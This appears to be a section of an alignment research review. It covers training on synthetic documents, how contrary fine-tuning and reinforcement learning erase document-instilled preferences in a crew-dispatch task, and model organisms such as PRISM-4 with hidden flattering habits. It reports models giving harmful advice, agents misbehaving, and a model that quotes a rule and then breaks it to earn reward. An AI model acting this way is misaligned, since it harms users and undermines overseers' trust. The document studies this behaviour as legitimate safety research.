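The quarantine experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows that documents can still affect a model after a large amount of unrelated training. After training on documents about quarantine mode, their model trained on 200,000 ordinary conversations (about 258 million tokens) that never mentioned the mode, and was then fine-tuned on harmful advice.

The documents still roughly halved misalignment outside the mode. Misalignment did not fall in a comparison model that had the same prompts during fine-tuning but was never trained on the documents. The prompts alone therefore can't explain the improvement, and what the first model had learned about the mode must have lasted through the chat training.

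Other versions of the harmful advice were written in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse. Models trained on these versions gave less harmful advice in ordinary answers but still carried over the style to some degree. The simulator account roughly predicts this, because the documents had explained why the advice was harmful but not why it was in German.

In this experiment the harmful fine-tuning agreed with the documents, which had described AIs misbehaving in exactly that mode. The explanations differ on whether to expect the leak that the team found, in which similar prompts, such as "simulation mode", brought back some of the bad behaviour:

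- If the training prompts call up a badly behaved persona, similar prompts should call it up to some extent too.
- A model obeying a remembered instruction should misbehave only in quarantine mode, and "simulation mode" is not the mode the documents named.
- A model acting on a belief should respect the same boundary, unless it believes that the two modes are much the same.
- If the documents supply only a weak prior, the harmful examples are strong evidence about how to answer under prompts like these, and the effect should spread to similar ones.

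The leak therefore fits a persona or a weak prior better than a precise instruction.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes another way to use a new token, without documents. The method freezes the model and trains only the numbers that represent the token, so that the token becomes associated with an unwanted trait. The token is then the whole system prompt during fine-tuning, and developers remove it from the model before release. Nobody can then type the token into a prompt, but the leak that O'Brien and colleagues found came from ordinary words, which people could still type.

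### 164 contrary examples

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training contradicts the documents. They took the 8,192 Dispatch fine-tuning problems on which the charter and the lowest cost gave the same answer, and replaced 164 of them (2%) with problems where the two rules gave different answers and the training answer contradicted the documents.

The table shows how often each model then chose the crew that the documents favoured. Each control was trained on unrelated web text and received the same fine-tuning.

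| Documents and model | Rules always agree: documents | Rules always agree: control | 2% contrary: documents | 2% contrary: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, GLM-4.5-Air | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| Charter, Gemma 3 27B | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| Charter, Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Cost, GLM-4.5-Air | 92% | 55% | 46% | 9% |
| Cost, Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 47% | 17% | 11% |
| Cost, Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 69% | 26% | 28% |

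In five of the six cases, most or all of the documents' advantage over the control disappeared. The exception was GLM trained on the cost documents. It chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time before the further training and 46% after, but its control fell just as far, so the documents still gave it a 37-point advantage. Baines and colleagues describe this model's preference as reversed, although in their results it still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's, by 46% to 38%. Training on more documents did little to preserve the preference for the charter's crew. Even after a billion tokens of charter training instead of 190 million, GLM chose that crew only 17% of the time.

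The 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens because they had two advantages. The other 8,028 problems fitted both rules equally well, so the model could learn which rule to use only from these 164. They were also demonstrations of the task on which the researchers tested the model. When the 164 examples favoured the charter, they raised charter choices in the Gemma 12B control from 22% to 65%, the same increase as 50 million tokens of charter documents had produced. In GLM, they raised charter choices in the control from 37% to 77%.

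(The paper variously gives the size of the contrary data as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens, and it doesn't define any of these counts. Its examples are 300 to 1,200 tokens long, which would put 164 of them between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. Only about 2% of that was the assistant's answer, the part on which the fine-tuning trained the model. The contrary answers therefore came to no more than about 4,000 tokens in each of two passes.)

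Contrary examples reduced the documents' advantage less when the rest of the fine-tuning supported the documents. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' email-agent experiment on Qwen2.5, replacing some of the good conversations with ones that contradicted the spec. With no contrary conversations, the model misbehaved 6% of the time if it had read the documents and 44% if it hadn't. With 2% contrary conversations, the rates were 31% and 65%. The gap shrank only from 38 to 34 points, but misconduct by the model that had read the documents rose about fivefold. With 20% contrary conversations, that model misbehaved 67% of the time, the same as with no training on the spec. Qwen3 returned to its starting level only when 80% of the conversations were contrary.

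Li and colleagues found more resistance to contrary data. But according to Baines and colleagues, the original paper's curve for Qwen2.5 starts at about 50% misconduct, although the paper gives 5% elsewhere. A model that already misbehaves half the time has less room to get worse.

### Endorsing the charter but choosing the cheaper crew

The charter-trained GLM model still endorsed the charter in conversation after the contrary examples had changed its choices. Baines and colleagues compared it with a version fine-tuned without contrary examples. They quizzed both on the charter's clauses and asked how they would pick a crew. They also asked about other settings, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the models would apply the charter's rules there. Some questions set a rule against profit, such as a fairness policy that entitles one supplier to the next order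 when another is cheaper. The two versions gave similar results throughout, so testing them only in conversation would not have revealed that one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

The researchers also varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. Without contrary examples, the model chose the charter's crew about equally often whatever the price difference. When contrary examples were included, it chose that crew less often as the difference grew.

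They then tried adding reminders to the prompts of Gemma 27B models after several kinds of fine-tuning. Telling the models to act as an AI dispatcher, or naming the charter and telling them to follow it, made no significant difference. The models followed the charter noticeably more often only when the prompt listed its rules in full.

**A changed persona.** If the contrary examples had turned the Assistant into a cost-cutter, its stated views should have changed too. Training on insecure code, after all, changes what models say on unrelated subjects. A supporter of the simulator account could reply that the model plays one character when it assigns crews and another when it chats. But in that case, a reminder to act as an AI dispatcher should have helped, because the charter documents describe dispatchers who follow the charter. (The reminders and the chat questions used different models,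 so this argument assumes that GLM would have responded to reminders as Gemma did.)

On the instruction account, the model learned the charter as an instruction, and the newer examples override it. That would explain why the model can still recite the rules. It doesn't explain why naming the charter didn't restore the behaviour, when writing out the same rules in the prompt did. If training on a text were much like putting it in the prompt, naming the charter should have been enough, because the model still knew the rules.

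One possible explanation is that the documents gave the model beliefs without a matching aim. They taught it what the charter says and that AI clerks follow it. The contrary examples then gave it a different aim, to save money, but no reason to doubt those beliefs. If so, the model's knowledge should survive while its choices change. This would also explain the price test, since a model that cares about money should mind a large difference more than a small one. However, the model also put rules before profit in conversation, which looks more like an aim than a belief. It may only have learned that this is what people say about such cases.

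**Direct evidence outweighs a weak prior.** Under the simulator account's conditioning formula, each contrary example lowers the odds that the charter is the right rule. If the documents had set those odds at 100 to 1 and each example cut them tenfold, three examples would reverse them. This explanation therefore predicts a quick reversal, and 164 examples should overwhelm almost any prior. It fits less well with the GLM model trained on documents about cost, because the examples should have overwhelmed that prior too.

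Another test fits poorly with the idea of a weak prior. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM on a mixture in which 10% of the problems favoured the charter, 10% favoured cost and the rest fitted both. The two kinds of evidence should have cancelled out, so that the documents determined the model's behaviour, but most of the documents' effect disappeared. The model might have inferred a clerk who follows neither rule consistently, but that explanation would need a third hypothesis that nobody had specified in advance.

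### When the model learns by trial and error

All these Dispatch experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. They used Gemma 4 26B and grafted the effect of the documents onto its public assistant version. Again, both rules gave the same answer to each problem, so the rewards never contradicted the charter.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model with the charter graft chose the charter's crew 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control. (The paper's text gives the gain as 34%, which doesn't match its table.) After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was about 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

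When the model could reason before answering, the graft gave it a moderate advantage over the control, though this advantage shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter's criteria to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could have learned only from the documents, but it then chose the cheaper crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

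A weak prior doesn't explain this loss, because neutral rewards are not evidence against the charter. The simulator account has a similar problem, since a clerk who follows the charter would have earned the same rewards as one who cuts costs. It can still explain the loss if the model wasn't capable enough to play the charter clerk well. The instruction account doesn't explain why a model would quote a rule and then break it, since there was no reason in the rewards to disobey. The belief account fits best if reinforcement learning gave the model the aim of earning the reward in the easiest way.

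The model probably learned to choose crews by cost, which is simpler than applying the charter's tie-breaks. Before any training on the task, the model with the charter graft chose the cheapest crew 32% of the time and the charter's crew 26% of the time, so reinforcement learning had more of the cost-based behaviour to strengthen. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by making the charter much simpler or the prices harder to add up.

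It would also reconcile the Dispatch result with the persistence that Kutasov and colleagues found. Their rewards favoured harmless behaviour, which the documents had already made more common. The rewards in Dispatch did not favour the charter in this way.

### Did the documents damage the models?

Before asking why an effect disappeared, one should check that it was a real change in how the model behaves. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warned that document training can damage a model in ways that distort later experiments. The warning came from largely the same team that built Dispatch. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it.)

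The team examined several collections of such models, including those Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on reports about the fictional PRISM-4. Most scored about as well as before on exam questions, but they followed instructions less reliably and their preferences were less consistent. Some also brought up their training documents without being asked. For example, when the prompt was just "Imagine a world", one model wrote about the opacity of AI systems like PRISM-4.

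In 18,584 outputs from the smaller Qwen versions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional laboratory behind it, although no prompt had told the models to be PRISM-4. In a sample of 300 of these outputs, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden habit as if it were an established fact. The salience account predicts this, since the topic has become easier to evoke everywhere. But a careless grader could mistake a remark that PRISM-4 flatters people for actual flattery, and further training that stopped such remarks would then seem to have removed a habit.

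Readers of the post raised serious objections. One, who helped build the PRISM-4 models, said the team had trained the Qwen versions without reasoning, in a new chat format. That probably explains why one of them used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. The team's main results came from the Llama versions. Another reader pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow precise instructions less well, but isn't necessarily damaged.

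Damage does not explain the Dispatch results well. Baines and colleagues found that their GLM models also had less consistent preferences than the original model, but the models' exam scores were largely unchanged. The controls had received as much midtraining as the charter models, but followed the charter far less often before the contrary examples. If the 164 examples had worked by repairing a damaged model, they would probably also have changed how it talked about the charter, but they did not.
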